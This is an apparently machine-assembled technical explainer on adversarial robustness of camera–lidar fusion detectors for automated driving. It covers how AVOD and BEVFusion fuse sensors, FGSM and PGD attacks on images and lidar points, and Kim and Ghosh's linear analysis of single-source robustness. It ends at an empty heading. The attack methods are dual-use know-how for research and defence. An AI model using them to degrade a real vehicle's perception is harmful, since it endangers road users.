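# Single-source robustness of camera–lidar fusion detectors under digital perturbations

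## How fusion detectors work and how one of their inputs is attacked

Single-source robustness is the ability of a model with several sensor inputs to stay accurate when exactly one input carries altered data. It comes up mostly in automated driving, where a car detects other road users with cameras and with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A fusion detector is a neural network that takes in both kinds of data and returns a list of boxes, each with a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist) and a confidence score. Engineers combine the sensors because each measures something the other misses, and because they hope a working sensor will compensate for a faulty one. An attack on one sensor's data tests whether the other can compensate in the worst case.

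A camera image is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A lidar point cloud is a list of points, each with three coordinates in metres and usually the strength of the returned pulse. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a car with six cameras, whose images are 1600 × 900 pixels, or about 1.4 million pixels each. Its one lidar spins 20 times per second and records at most 1.4 million points per second, so a full turn covers the car's whole surroundings with at most 70,000 points. Those points are accurate to about 2 cm, whereas distance is hard to recover from an image. The paper also compares a lidar-only detector with a camera-only one. The lidar detector scored much higher on cars (68.4 against 47.8 on the average-precision scale explained below) but much lower on bicycles (1.1 against 24.5). Bicycles are thin and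 return few pulses, though the camera model had also received extra training on rare classes.

### From two inputs to one list of boxes

*Joint 3D Proposal Generation and Object Detection from View Aggregation* (Ku, Mozifian and colleagues, 2017) introduced AVOD, a detector that later robustness experiments used repeatedly. AVOD first turns the point cloud into a map seen from above, the bird's-eye view (BEV). It keeps the points up to 70 m ahead and 40 m to either side, lays a grid of 0.1 m cells over the ground and computes six numbers per cell. Five are the heights of the highest point in each of five horizontal slices between 0 and 2.5 m, and the sixth increases with the number of points in the cell. Two networks of the same design then process the BEV map and the camera image separately. Each produces a feature map, a grid of learned numbers describing what is at each place.

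AVOD next spreads candidate boxes over the scene and discards those that contain no lidar points, which leaves 80,000 to 100,000. For each remaining box, it cuts the matching patch out of both feature maps, resizes the two patches to the same shape and averages them element by element. A few more layers use the average to estimate whether the box holds an object and how to move and resize the box. The best candidates (300 for cars during inference) go through a second round with larger patches, averaged in the same way, and the last layers output the box, its heading and its class. A final filter removes overlapping duplicates.

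Averaging the two sensors' features passes on half of any change an attacker makes to either one, regardless of the other sensor's data. AVOD also drops candidates without lidar points, so if an attacker removes all of an object's points, AVOD misses the object even when it is clearly visible in the camera image.

Newer detectors often combine camera and lidar features on the BEV grid itself. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang et al., 2022) uses a network that estimates, for every position in the camera's feature map, how likely each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 m is. The network spreads the camera feature along the line of sight, weighted by these probabilities, sums the features in each ground cell, and stacks the result with the lidar features. More convolutional layers mix the two, and the detection layers predict boxes. The distances are estimated from the image alone, so altered pixels can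 presumably change where a camera feature is placed as well as what it contains.

### Where the sensors meet, and in what form

Surveys classify fusion detectors by the stage at which they combine data. In *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), early fusion combines raw data, mid-level (intermediate) fusion combines learned features, and late fusion combines the decisions of separate detectors. According to *DepthFusion* (2025), intermediate fusion has gradually become mainstream.

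Papers define the fusion types differently. *End-to-End 3-D Spatiotemporal Perception with Multimodal Fusion and V2X Collaboration* (2025) classifies AVOD as early fusion. *PF3Det* (2025) defines intermediate fusion as anything between the two extremes, including fusion at the stage where a network proposes candidate boxes, which would cover AVOD. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020), Wang, Wu and colleagues built two versions of the image detector YOLOv4. Their early version feeds camera and lidar data into the first layer together. Their "late" version runs two separate feature extractors and joins the features just before the layers that draw the boxes, which is intermediate fusion by *PF3Det*'s definition. Their findings about late fusion may therefore not hold for a system that merges finished boxes.

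The form of the lidar input matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues projected the points onto the camera image to make a depth map, in which each pixel holds a distance. Lidar points cover only a small part of an image, so they gave each empty pixel the value of the nearest filled pixel and recorded how far away that pixel was in a second map. A depth map lines up with the image pixel by pixel, but Liu and colleagues point out that two neighbouring pixels can belong to surfaces far apart in space. A BEV map preserves horizontal distances and gives each object its own patch of ground, though the patches are small. *Multi-View 3D Object Detection Network for Autonomous Driving* (2016) reports that they cover 5 to 40 cells at a resolution of 0.1 m.

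AVOD was much more vulnerable to lidar attacks than the YOLO models. Wang and colleagues suggested that this may be because AVOD's BEV map preserves every shift of a point, while projection and interpolation smooth out part of each shift in the YOLO models' depth maps. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that the input format is the cause.

### How researchers measure accuracy

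Three driving datasets supply most of the test scenes. KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe and released in 2012, pairs front-facing camera images with lidar scans and grades objects as easy, moderate or hard to detect. The Waymo Open Dataset, introduced in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each, with synchronised lidar and camera data. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, also 20 seconds each, with cameras and lidar that cover 360 degrees around the car.

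The usual score for a detector is average precision (AP). An evaluator goes down the detector's list of boxes from most to least confident and, after each box, computes precision (the share of boxes so far that match a real object) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under the precision–recall curve for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes.

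Datasets differ in how they match predicted boxes to true ones. On KITTI, the overlap of the two boxes divided by the total space they cover must be at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) gives the same thresholds for Waymo. nuScenes uses only the distance between box centres on the ground, and averages AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. A box that is 1.5 m off therefore counts as a match at two of the four limits, while a pedestrian box with that error would not overlap the true box. As a result, an attack that shifts boxes sideways can appear severe on KITTI but moderate on nuScenes.

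nuScenes also has a combined score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). It takes five average errors of the matched boxes (position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing), caps each at 1, and computes

$$\text{NDS}=\tfrac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,\text{error}_k)\big)\Big].$$

The two single-sensor detectors that Caesar and colleagues compared had almost equal mAP, 30.5 for lidar and 30.4 for camera. NDS was 45.3 for lidar but 38.4 for camera, mainly because the camera detector made larger errors in position and velocity. Its mean velocity error of 1.55 m/s was above the metric's cap, so the velocity term added nothing to its NDS.

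### The attack as an optimisation problem

A detector has parameters θ, which training has fixed, and a loss L, a number that grows as its output gets further from the true boxes y. Training lowers the loss by changing θ. An attacker raises it by changing the input. Wang and colleagues write the problem for any number of sensors, and with only sensor i under attack it becomes

$$\max_{\delta_i}\;L\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_i+m_i\odot\delta_i,\dots,x_n;\theta),\,y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon_i,\;\;\delta_j=0\ \text{for}\ j\neq i.$$

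The perturbation δ is the changes added to the input, and ε is the perturbation budget. Most of these experiments measure δ by its largest absolute entry (the ℓ∞ norm), so a budget of 2 lets every colour value change by up to 2. The mask m is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the changes to a region. Wang and colleagues used a mask of all ones for attacks on the whole input, and another with ones only inside the boxes of cars. The last condition makes the attack single-source because it leaves the data from every other sensor unchanged. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the same condition for cameras and radar to isolate how a disturbance in one sensor spreads through the fusion.

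The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solves this problem roughly in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, meaning how much the loss would rise for a small increase in each number. Every number then moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

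$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

For example, if three colour values are 120, 64 and 254, the budget ε is 2, and the gradients have the signs plus, minus and plus, FGSM gives 122, 62 and 256. The last is reduced to 255, the highest value an image can store. No one would notice changes this small, but they work because there are so many of them. If the gradient has average size g over n numbers, the loss rises by roughly εgn, and a 1600 × 900 colour image has 4.3 million numbers. Random noise of the same size raises the loss at some pixels and lowers it at others, so its effects mostly cancel. Experiments with random noise therefore measure something quite different from experiments with optimised attacks, even at equal budgets.

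Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as its one-step version. After each step, a projection pulls any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed one. With steps of 1 and the same three values, a run might go like this:

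| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 120 | 64 | 254 |
| FGSM, one step of 2 | 122 | 62 | 255 |
| PGD, step 1 (signs +, −, +) | 121 | 63 | 255 |
| PGD, step 2 (signs +, +, +) | 122 | 64 | 255 |
| PGD, step 3 (signs +, +, −) | 122 | 65 | 254 |

At step 3 the first value would have reached 123, but the projection returned it to 122. The second value's gradient changed sign once the other pixels had moved. The extra steps let PGD follow that change, so it ended on the opposite side of the clean value from FGSM.

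PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests that much better attacks of this type are hard to find. However, they tested small image classifiers, and a fusion detector is a much larger system. A detector's accuracy under PGD is therefore best treated as an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst perturbation.

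### Moving, deleting and adding lidar points

The same steps work on a lidar point, with metres in place of colour values. Suppose a point lies 20.00 m ahead, 3.00 m to the left and 0.80 m up, and each coordinate can shift by at most 0.3 m, the budget Wang and colleagues used in training their YOLO models. If the gradient signs are plus, minus, plus, FGSM moves the point to (20.30, 2.70, 1.10). PGD with steps of 0.1 m might move it in the same direction twice, to (20.20, 2.80, 1.00), before the sign of the sideways gradient flips. Two more steps then bring it to (20.30, 3.00, 1.10), because the projection limits the forward and upward shifts to 0.3 m.

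A shift of 0.3 m crosses three cells on AVOD's map, where an average pedestrian covers only about eight by six cells. Raising the point from 0.80 to 1.10 m also moves it into a different height slice. If the model reads depth maps, the attacker has to rebuild the map after every step with a differentiable interpolation routine.

Budgets in metres aren't all measured the same way either. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali et al., 2025) limits the straight-line distance each point travels. A shift of 0.3 m along all three axes is 0.52 m long, so with a limit of 0.3 m, the projection would shrink it to about 0.17 m per axis.

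Their framework also deletes and adds points. To delete, it scores each point by the size of the loss gradient at that point, removes the highest-scoring point, recomputes the scores and repeats. To add, it places new points on top of the highest-scoring ones, then shifts them to raise the loss, with a penalty for deviating from the original shape. The natural budget for both is a number of points, which is another unit again.

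All these methods need the gradient of some model. A white-box attack uses the target's own gradient, so the attacker must know the target's architecture and parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model and applies it unchanged to the target. For instance, Wang and colleagues computed image perturbations on a camera-only detector and fed them to a fusion detector. This kind of attacker doesn't need to know how the target combines its sensors or what the lidar recorded.

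### Scores for single-source robustness

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, define the single-source adversarial performance of a model f with respect to source i as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x_i+\delta,\,x_{-i}),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for all the other sources, left clean. The maximum sits inside the average, so the attacker may choose a fresh perturbation for every scene. In spite of its name the quantity is a loss, and lower is better. Subtracting the average loss on clean data gives the model's sensitivity to source i. A camera–lidar detector has two such numbers, one per sensor, and in experiments researchers usually report AP under attack in their place.

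Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, boil the per-sensor results down further. They corrupt one source at a time and record the AP each time. The lowest of these scores is minAP, and the largest gap between any two of them is maxDiffAP. (Their training loss MAXSSN rests on the same worst-source idea.) Three invented detectors show how the metrics behave:

| Detector | Clean AP | AP, camera corrupted | AP, lidar corrupted | minAP | maxDiffAP |
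|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| B | 78 | 55 | 51 | 51 | 4 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Detector B is the best of the three if either sensor might fail, although A performs much better with a bad camera. Detector C has a perfect maxDiffAP but is the worst of the three, so maxDiffAP is of little use without minAP.

### Unlike budgets, and what "digital" leaves out

Both metrics depend on how strongly the experimenter perturbs each sensor's data, and colour values and metres have no common scale. Wang and colleagues call the two kinds of perturbation "not directly comparable" and use separate symbols for their budgets, ε for pixels and γ for points. Kim and Ghosh, who used random noise with standard deviations of about 191 colour levels and 0.15 m, acknowledged that equal noise levels are hard to set across such different data. A different sensor might have appeared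 weaker if they had halved the image noise or doubled the lidar noise.

Camera and lidar budgets are hard to compare, even when each is measured against its sensor's precision. An image stores colours in steps of 1, so a budget of 2 is two steps, while 0.3 m is fifteen times the 2 cm accuracy of the nuScenes lidar. However, two steps of colour and two units of lidar error may not be equally hard to notice or to produce. Giving both inputs the same number doesn't help much either. Yang and colleagues turn lidar into a depth map and allow a change of 16/256 on every input, which would let a surface move by 5 m if the map covered 80 m evenly. Any claim that lidar is weaker than the camera, or stronger, therefore holds only for the budgets used. Comparing two models under the same attack on the same sensor avoids this problem.

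The attacks described so far are digital, meaning they change the data after the sensor has recorded it. The attacker needs access to the data on its way to the detector. The attack formula doesn't require the altered data to be physically possible, and often it isn't. A lidar measures distance along the direction of each laser pulse, for example, but PGD also moves points sideways to where no pulse went. Wang and colleagues imitate physical attacks by confining changes to the boxes of cars, but this doesn't ensure that the changes could be printed on a car door or would stay stable as the car drives past. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) accordingly treats digital point-cloud manipulation and physical interventions as separate threats. A physical attack may not fit the single-source problem, since a solid object placed on the road tends to change both the image and the point cloud.

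## Why redundant sensors do not guarantee robustness: the linear analysis

Kim and Ghosh start from the fact that adding a sensor can't reduce the information available about a scene, because all the sources together have at least as much mutual information with the target as any one alone. They then use a linear model, simple enough to solve by hand, to show that overlap between sensors does not always protect a fusion model against a fault in one of them, despite the common hope that it does. A linear fusion model can fit clean data perfectly and still depend almost entirely on one source for information that both sources carry.

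### A target with private and shared parts

The target y is a number with three components:

$$y=\beta_1^{T}z_1+\beta_2^{T}z_2+\beta_3^{T}z_3.$$

Source 1 carries the information z₁ and z₃, and source 2 carries z₂ and z₃, so the model receives the shared component z₃ twice. Each β is a list of weights that set how much its component matters. Kim and Ghosh suggest, for example, colour for z₁, depth for z₂, and for z₃ whatever lets both sensors register that an object is there.

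The fusion model is a weighted sum of everything it receives:

$$f=\underbrace{\beta_1^{T}z_1+g_1^{T}z_3}_{\text{from source 1}}\;+\;\underbrace{\beta_2^{T}z_2+g_2^{T}z_3}_{\text{from source 2}}.$$

On clean data the two copies of z₃ are identical, so any weights g₁ and g₂ with g₁ + g₂ = β₃ give exactly the right answer. If β₃ is the scalar 10, the splits 5 + 5, 0.1 + 9.9 and 30 − 20 all have zero error, however much clean data is used to compare them.

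Suppose a fault adds 1 to source 2's copy of z₃ and does not affect source 1. The output is wrong by 5 under the first split, by 9.9 under the second and by 20 under the third, even though all three models receive the same redundant data. The second split resembles Kim and Ghosh's motivating example, in which source 1 has a negligible share Δ of the weight. Faults in source 1's copy of z₃ then have little effect on the output, while faults in source 2's copy pass through almost in full.

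The paper assumes this lopsided split rather than deriving it from training. The standard least-squares solution, computed with a pseudo-inverse, gives each source exactly half of β₃, as a footnote in the paper notes. Gradient descent on the linear model behaves similarly. Both copies of z₃ are the same number, so both weights receive the same gradient and the difference between them never changes. If β₃ is 4 and the two weights start at 0.01 and 0.04, they end at 1.985 and 2.015. The linear analysis therefore shows that a perfect fit doesn't guarantee robustness, but it gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a badly lopsided model.

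### The best split under random noise

To compare splits, Kim and Ghosh define a loss called MAXSSN, for "maximum single source noise". It adds noise εᵢ to one source at a time and takes the worst result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAXSSN}}(f,\epsilon)=\max_i\;\mathcal{L}\big(y,\,f(x_i+\epsilon_i,\;x_{-i})\big).$$

MAXSSN corrupts one whole sensor with random noise, and only the choice of sensor is adversarial. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) earlier applied a similar idea to linear classifiers. It trains a classifier to minimise the loss after an adversary sets up to K input features to zero in each example, choosing those that contribute most to the correct answer. In a synthetic test with one highly informative feature out of twenty, a standard classifier's error rose as that feature was deleted more often, while the error of the classifier trained this way stayed roughly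 constant.

In the linear model, suppose every number from source 1 receives independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The output is then wrong by β₁ᵀε₁ + g₁ᵀε₃, where ε₁ and ε₃ are the noise on z₁ and on source 1's copy of z₃. The cross terms average out, so the expected squared error is σ²(‖β₁‖² + ‖g₁‖²), where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Noise in source 2 gives σ²(‖β₂‖² + ‖g₂‖²). Changing β₁ or β₂ would spoil the fit on clean data, which leaves only the split to choose:

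$$\min_{g_1+g_2=\beta_3}\;\max\big\{\|\beta_1\|^2+\|g_1\|^2,\;\;\|\beta_2\|^2+\|g_2\|^2\big\}.$$

The best g₁ is a multiple of β₃. Any component in another direction would need an equal and opposite one in g₂, and both would add error. So g₁ = tβ₃ and g₂ = (1 − t)β₃ for some share t, and the two errors (divided by σ²) are

$$\|\beta_1\|^2+t^2\|\beta_3\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\beta_2\|^2+(1-t)^2\|\beta_3\|^2.$$

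As t goes from 0 to 1, the first error rises and the second falls. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, which happens at

$$t^*=\frac12\Big(1+\frac{\|\beta_2\|^2-\|\beta_1\|^2}{\|\beta_3\|^2}\Big),\qquad g_1^*=t^*\beta_3.$$

The formula in the paper's main text leaves out the factor β₃, but the proof in the appendix includes it. The source with the larger private part should carry less of the shared weight, because noise in that source already causes more error. If ‖β₁‖² and ‖β₂‖² differ by ‖β₃‖² or more, the errors don't cross between 0 and 1, and it is best to put all the shared weight on the source with the smaller private part.

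Training on noise in all sources at once instead minimises the sum of the two errors. This sum depends on the split only through t² + (1 − t)², so it is lowest at t = ½. The table shows an example with σ² = 1 and squared norms of 1, 4 and 9 for β₁, β₂ and β₃.

| Share of β₃ on source 1 | Error, source 1 noisy | Error, source 2 noisy | Worst single source | Error, both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
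| 0 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| 1/2 (all-source training) | 3.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 9.5 |
| 2/3 (MAXSSN optimum) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The even split's worst error is 25% above the optimum in this example. By the same formulas, the excess can never be more than a third. It reaches that limit when source 1 has no private part and ‖β₂‖² is half of ‖β₃‖². If the two private parts are equally large, the even split is optimal. Putting all the shared weight on one source can make the worst error up to four times the optimum, and for splits like 30 − 20 the ratio has no limit. In the linear model, avoiding a lopsided split therefore matters much more than choosing between noise in one source and noise in all of them.

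All of these figures assume the same noise variance in both sources. If the noise in source 2 has twice the standard deviation, its errors are four times as large. At a share of 2/3 they reach 20, and the best the model can do is move all the shared weight to source 1, which gives errors of 10 and 16. The "balanced" split for a camera and a lidar therefore depends on how the experimenter sets the noise.

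### The best split under an attack

An attacker can choose the sign of every change so that none cancel. For this case, Kim and Ghosh switch from regression to classification. The label y is the sign of the same three-part sum as before, either +1 or −1. The classifier's prediction is the sign of f, so its margin, y·f, is positive when the prediction is right. Training uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), which falls as the margin grows.

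The adversarial version of MAXSSN is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADVMAXSSN}}(f)=\max_i\;\max_{\eta_i\in S_i}\;\mathcal{L}\big(y,\,f(x_i+\eta_i,\;x_{-i})\big),$$

where Sᵢ is the set of allowed changes to source i. The inner maximum is the best attack on one source, and the outer one picks the source where it does most harm. Yang and colleagues credit Kim and Ghosh with formulating the adversarial problem, though they add that earlier experiments had covered only corruptions such as blurring and dropout.

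Suppose every number in the attacked source can change by at most ε. Changing an input with weight w can then reduce the margin by at most ε|w|, and the attacker achieves the maximum reduction for all inputs at once by moving each one by ε against the sign of its weight. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues point out is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other change within the budget does more damage. In their test on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens, an attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

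An attack on source 1 therefore lowers the margin by ε(‖β₁‖₁ + ‖g₁‖₁), and an attack on source 2 lowers it by ε(‖β₂‖₁ + ‖g₂‖₁), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in w. These amounts are the same for every scene, so the best split minimises the larger of the two.

The larger of two numbers can't be below their average, and ‖g₁‖₁ + ‖g₂‖₁ can't be below ‖β₃‖₁, because g₁ and g₂ add up to β₃. The worst loss of margin is therefore at least

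$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\big(\|\beta_1\|_1+\|\beta_2\|_1+\|\beta_3\|_1\big).$$

A split reaches this minimum if each weight in β₃ is divided into parts that don't have opposite signs (5 + 5 is fine, but 30 − 20 isn't) and attacks on the two sources reduce the margin by the same amount. Both conditions can be met together whenever ‖β₁‖₁ and ‖β₂‖₁ differ by at most ‖β₃‖₁. If they differ by more, the optimum again puts all the shared weight on the source with the smaller private part.

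### Training against attacks on all sources

Kim and Ghosh go on to ask whether this special loss is needed at all. Ordinary adversarial training would attack both sources at once, and the combined attack lowers the margin by

$$\varepsilon\big(\|\beta_1\|_1+\|\beta_2\|_1+\|g_1\|_1+\|g_2\|_1\big).$$

They conclude that if the private parts differ by no more than the shared part, all-source training gives the same ADVMAXSSN loss as training for single-source attacks, and so would give the same protection. They call the result surprising. It would be useful because training would not need separate attacks on each sensor.

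The paper's own formulas don't support so strong a conclusion. Take single weights β₁ = β₂ = 1 and β₃ = 4, which easily meet the condition:

| g₁, g₂ | Margin lost, source 1 attacked | Margin lost, source 2 attacked | Worst single source | Margin lost, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 3ε | 3ε | 3ε | 6ε |
| 1, 3 | 2ε | 4ε | 4ε | 6ε |
| 0, 4 | 1ε | 5ε | 5ε | 6ε |
| 5, −1 | 6ε | 2ε | 6ε | 8ε |

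All-source training rules out the last row, but the first three rows are equally good solutions under its objective. Every other split with both weights between 0 and 4 is equally good too. Across these solutions, the worst single-source loss ranges from 3ε to 5ε. If a clean scene has a margin of 4ε, the first model classifies it correctly under any single-source attack, but an attack on source 2 makes the third model misclassify it.

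The error is in the appendix. Midway through, the proof shows that attacks on the two sources must reduce the margin by the same amount. The final statement of the solution drops this condition and lets each source's share of a weight take any value from 0 to 1. That full range is also the set of solutions to the all-source problem, so the two kinds of training appear equivalent. With the condition restored, the single-source solutions are only a subset of the all-source ones. The equality holds for a balanced solution, but all-source training does not favor one.

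Random noise led to a single answer because its errors depend on squared weights. The splits 2 + 2 and 1 + 3 have the same sum of absolute values, but their sums of squares are 8 and 10, so a squared penalty favours the even split. The same contrast appears in two standard methods for keeping regression weights small. As Breheny explains in course notes for the University of Iowa, ridge regression, which penalises squares, always has a unique solution, but the lasso, which penalises absolute values, sometimes has several. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that adversarial training of a linear regression can be equivalent to either method.

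In practice, the starting weights and the training algorithm would break the tie. As long as g₁ and g₂ have the same sign, attacks on both sources change their gradients equally, so gradient descent from small weights would again end near the even split. That split happens to be balanced in the example above, but it would not be if β₂ were 3 instead of 1. A single-source attack could then reduce the margin by up to 5ε under the even split, compared with 4ε under the balanced split of 3 and 1. An attack on all sources would reduce it by up to 8ε under either split. All-source training may well give good single-source protection, but its objective does not ensure it.

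Later experiments also suggest treating the sources separately. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports attacks on one modality at a time and finds that some modalities are much more vulnerable than others. Its training method therefore measures and reduces the sensitivity of each modality.

### What changes in deep networks

Adding a layer changes how training splits the shared feature's weight between the two sources. Suppose each source's weight on that feature is the product of two equal factors, as in the simplest two-layer branch. Gradient descent with small steps then changes each weight in proportion to its current size, which preserves the ratio of the two weights instead of their difference. Weights that start at 0.01 and 0.04 and must add up to 4 now end at 0.8 and 3.2, whereas in the one-layer model they ended at 1.985 and 2.015. With private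 weights of 1, the worst single-source attack reduces the margin by 4.2ε, compared with about 3ε in the one-layer model. Kim and Ghosh's assumption of a lopsided split therefore seems more realistic for deep models than for the linear model they analysed.

Research on how multi-input networks learn, mostly outside driving, supports this. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) shows that linear networks with late fusion learn one source first and never learn the second if the two are fully redundant. With early fusion, they learn both together. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for a small nonlinear classifier with late fusion. Joint training develops good features for only a subset of the sources, and the random starting weights help decide which ones. The proof covers data in which each source is sometimes insufficient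 by itself, so the network can neglect a source it needs.

Early training can also affect which inputs a network uses. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, fed the two halves of each image into separate branches of a network and added the branches' features together. They blurred the input to one branch for the first part of training, then trained for 180 more epochs on normal images. If the blur lasted long enough, the units in the last layer ended up responding only to the branch that had always been sharp. The two inputs were equally informative by design, so a difference in information can't explain the result. Kleinman and colleagues also found that deep linear networks eventually recover from such early interference, while nonlinear ones may not.

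More recent evidence comes from models that lose a source completely. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 combinations of architecture and dataset for classifying text with images. In 26 of them, a model trained on both inputs and tested on text alone did worse than a model trained only on text, even though both had the same text to work with. Removing the image lowered the two-input models' F1 score by 4.74 points on average and by 20.29 in the worst case. The study removed images rather than attacking them, and it tested text-and-image classifiers, so its results bear more on whether redundancy provides robustness in general than on any particular detector.

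Kim and Ghosh's solution is also hard to apply directly, because it requires knowing which weights handle shared information. In the linear model these are g₁ and g₂, which training can adjust freely while the rest stay fixed. Kim and Ghosh acknowledge that such weights are hard to identify in a real detector. They may not even exist as separate weights, since *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces some failures of multi-input models to single neurons in the fusion layers that mix features from several sources. Kim and Ghosh therefore trained the whole network, alternating clean and noisy batches. This encourages a perfect fit on clean data but no longer enforces it, and they attribute a small loss of clean accuracy to this.

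One of Kim and Ghosh's experiments partly contradicts the linear prediction. They built a version of the AVOD detector that stacks the features of the two sensors, as the linear model does, and retrained only its later layers. According to the theory, training on the MAXSSN loss should give a better worst-source score than training on noise in both sensors. Instead, it gave a lower minAP for 3D detection of easy cars, 64.4 against 68.2, and was ahead by less than a point for moderate and hard cars. A faster variant, which alternates between the sensors without looking for the worse one, reached only 44.3 on easy cars. Kim and Ghosh suggest that stacking allows overly complex combinations of features, which are hard to optimise without stronger guidance.

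The reviewers at NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, noticed the gap between the analysis and the detector. One complained that the two training algorithms were "suddenly" proposed and asked why the faster one works if it ignores the maximum. After reading Kim and Ghosh's reply, this reviewer still saw no proof that the algorithms converge or limit the loss, but raised the score to 6 because the paper was the first to formalise single-source robustness. Another reviewer objected to the claim that the method preserves clean accuracy, since the scores for moderately difficult cars had fallen by about 5 and 7 points, and wanted tests on more tasks and models. None of the three reviews mentions the adversarial result in the appendix. The summary review called the submission "a borderline paper".

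Two reviewers questioned the setting. One thought that noise usually affects several sources at once, though the authors' reply satisfied them. The other asked what happens with more than two sources, or with other dependencies between them. The linear model gives a partial answer for attacks. If four sensors each have a private weight of 1 and divide a shared weight of 4 equally, an attack on any one of them reduces the margin by 2ε, compared with 3ε for two sensors. But four sensors also allow many more splits that fit clean data perfectly. One of these puts the whole shared weight on a single sensor, and an attack on that sensor reduces the margin by 5ε.

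## What makes one source weaker than another: margins, sensitivity and guarantees

In the linear model, the weights on a source determine how far an attack on it can lower the margin. A deep model first turns each input into features, and this step may magnify a small change in one source while barely responding to a change in another. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound that includes both the weights and this sensitivity. For each source, the bound gives a distance within which no attack on that source alone can change the model's answer.

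### Three numbers for each source

Their model is a classifier with two inputs. A separate encoder turns each input into a list of features, and one linear layer computes a score for every class from the two lists joined end to end. The model's answer is the true class y as long as y scores higher than every competing class j. The difference between the two scores is

$$M=c_1\zeta_1+c_2\zeta_2+b.$$

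Here ζ is the margin of a source, which is how far its features lie on the correct side of the boundary where that source alone would give both classes equal scores. The factor c is the classifier's weight on this margin, formally the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The constant b doesn't depend on the input.

The third number, τ, limits how fast the margin can change. If the input moves by a distance r, ζ changes by at most τr. Distance here is straight-line (ℓ2) distance over all the numbers in the input, whereas most experiments on driving detectors limit the change to each value separately.

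Suppose an attacker changes source 1 and leaves source 2 clean. To change the answer from y to j, the attack must bring M down to zero. A perturbation of size r₁ lowers ζ₁ by at most τ₁r₁, and so lowers M by at most c₁τ₁r₁. The attack therefore needs

$$r_1\ge\frac{M}{c_1\tau_1},\qquad\text{and for source 2 alone}\qquad r_2\ge\frac{M}{c_2\tau_2}.$$

The numerator is the same in both bounds because it describes the clean scene. Only the denominator differs, and Yang, Wei and colleagues call this product, c times τ, the vulnerability indicator. If the attacker changes both sources, M falls by at most c₁τ₁r₁ + c₂τ₂r₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total size of the perturbation must then be at least

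$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2+(c_2\tau_2)^2}}.$$

An invented example, with b = 0:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin ζ | 1.5 | 1 |
| Weight c | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution to M | 3 | 1 |
| Sensitivity τ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Indicator c·τ | 4 | 0.5 |
| Guaranteed radius if only this source is attacked | 1 | 8 |

The combined margin is 4. With both sources under attack, the guaranteed radius is 4/√16.25, or about 0.99, which is only slightly smaller than when source 1 alone is under attack.

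The clean source also adds robustness, because its margin is part of M. If better training raised ζ₂ from 1 to 5 without changing anything else, M would be 8 and both radii would double. In this theory, redundancy protects a model because a confident lidar branch increases the size of the attack needed on the camera.

With more than two classes, the guarantee is the smallest radius over all the wrong classes, which may not come from the class with the closest score. For example, a class with a margin of 6 and an indicator of 12 would reduce the radius for source 1 to 0.5.

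### Lower bounds don't rank the sources

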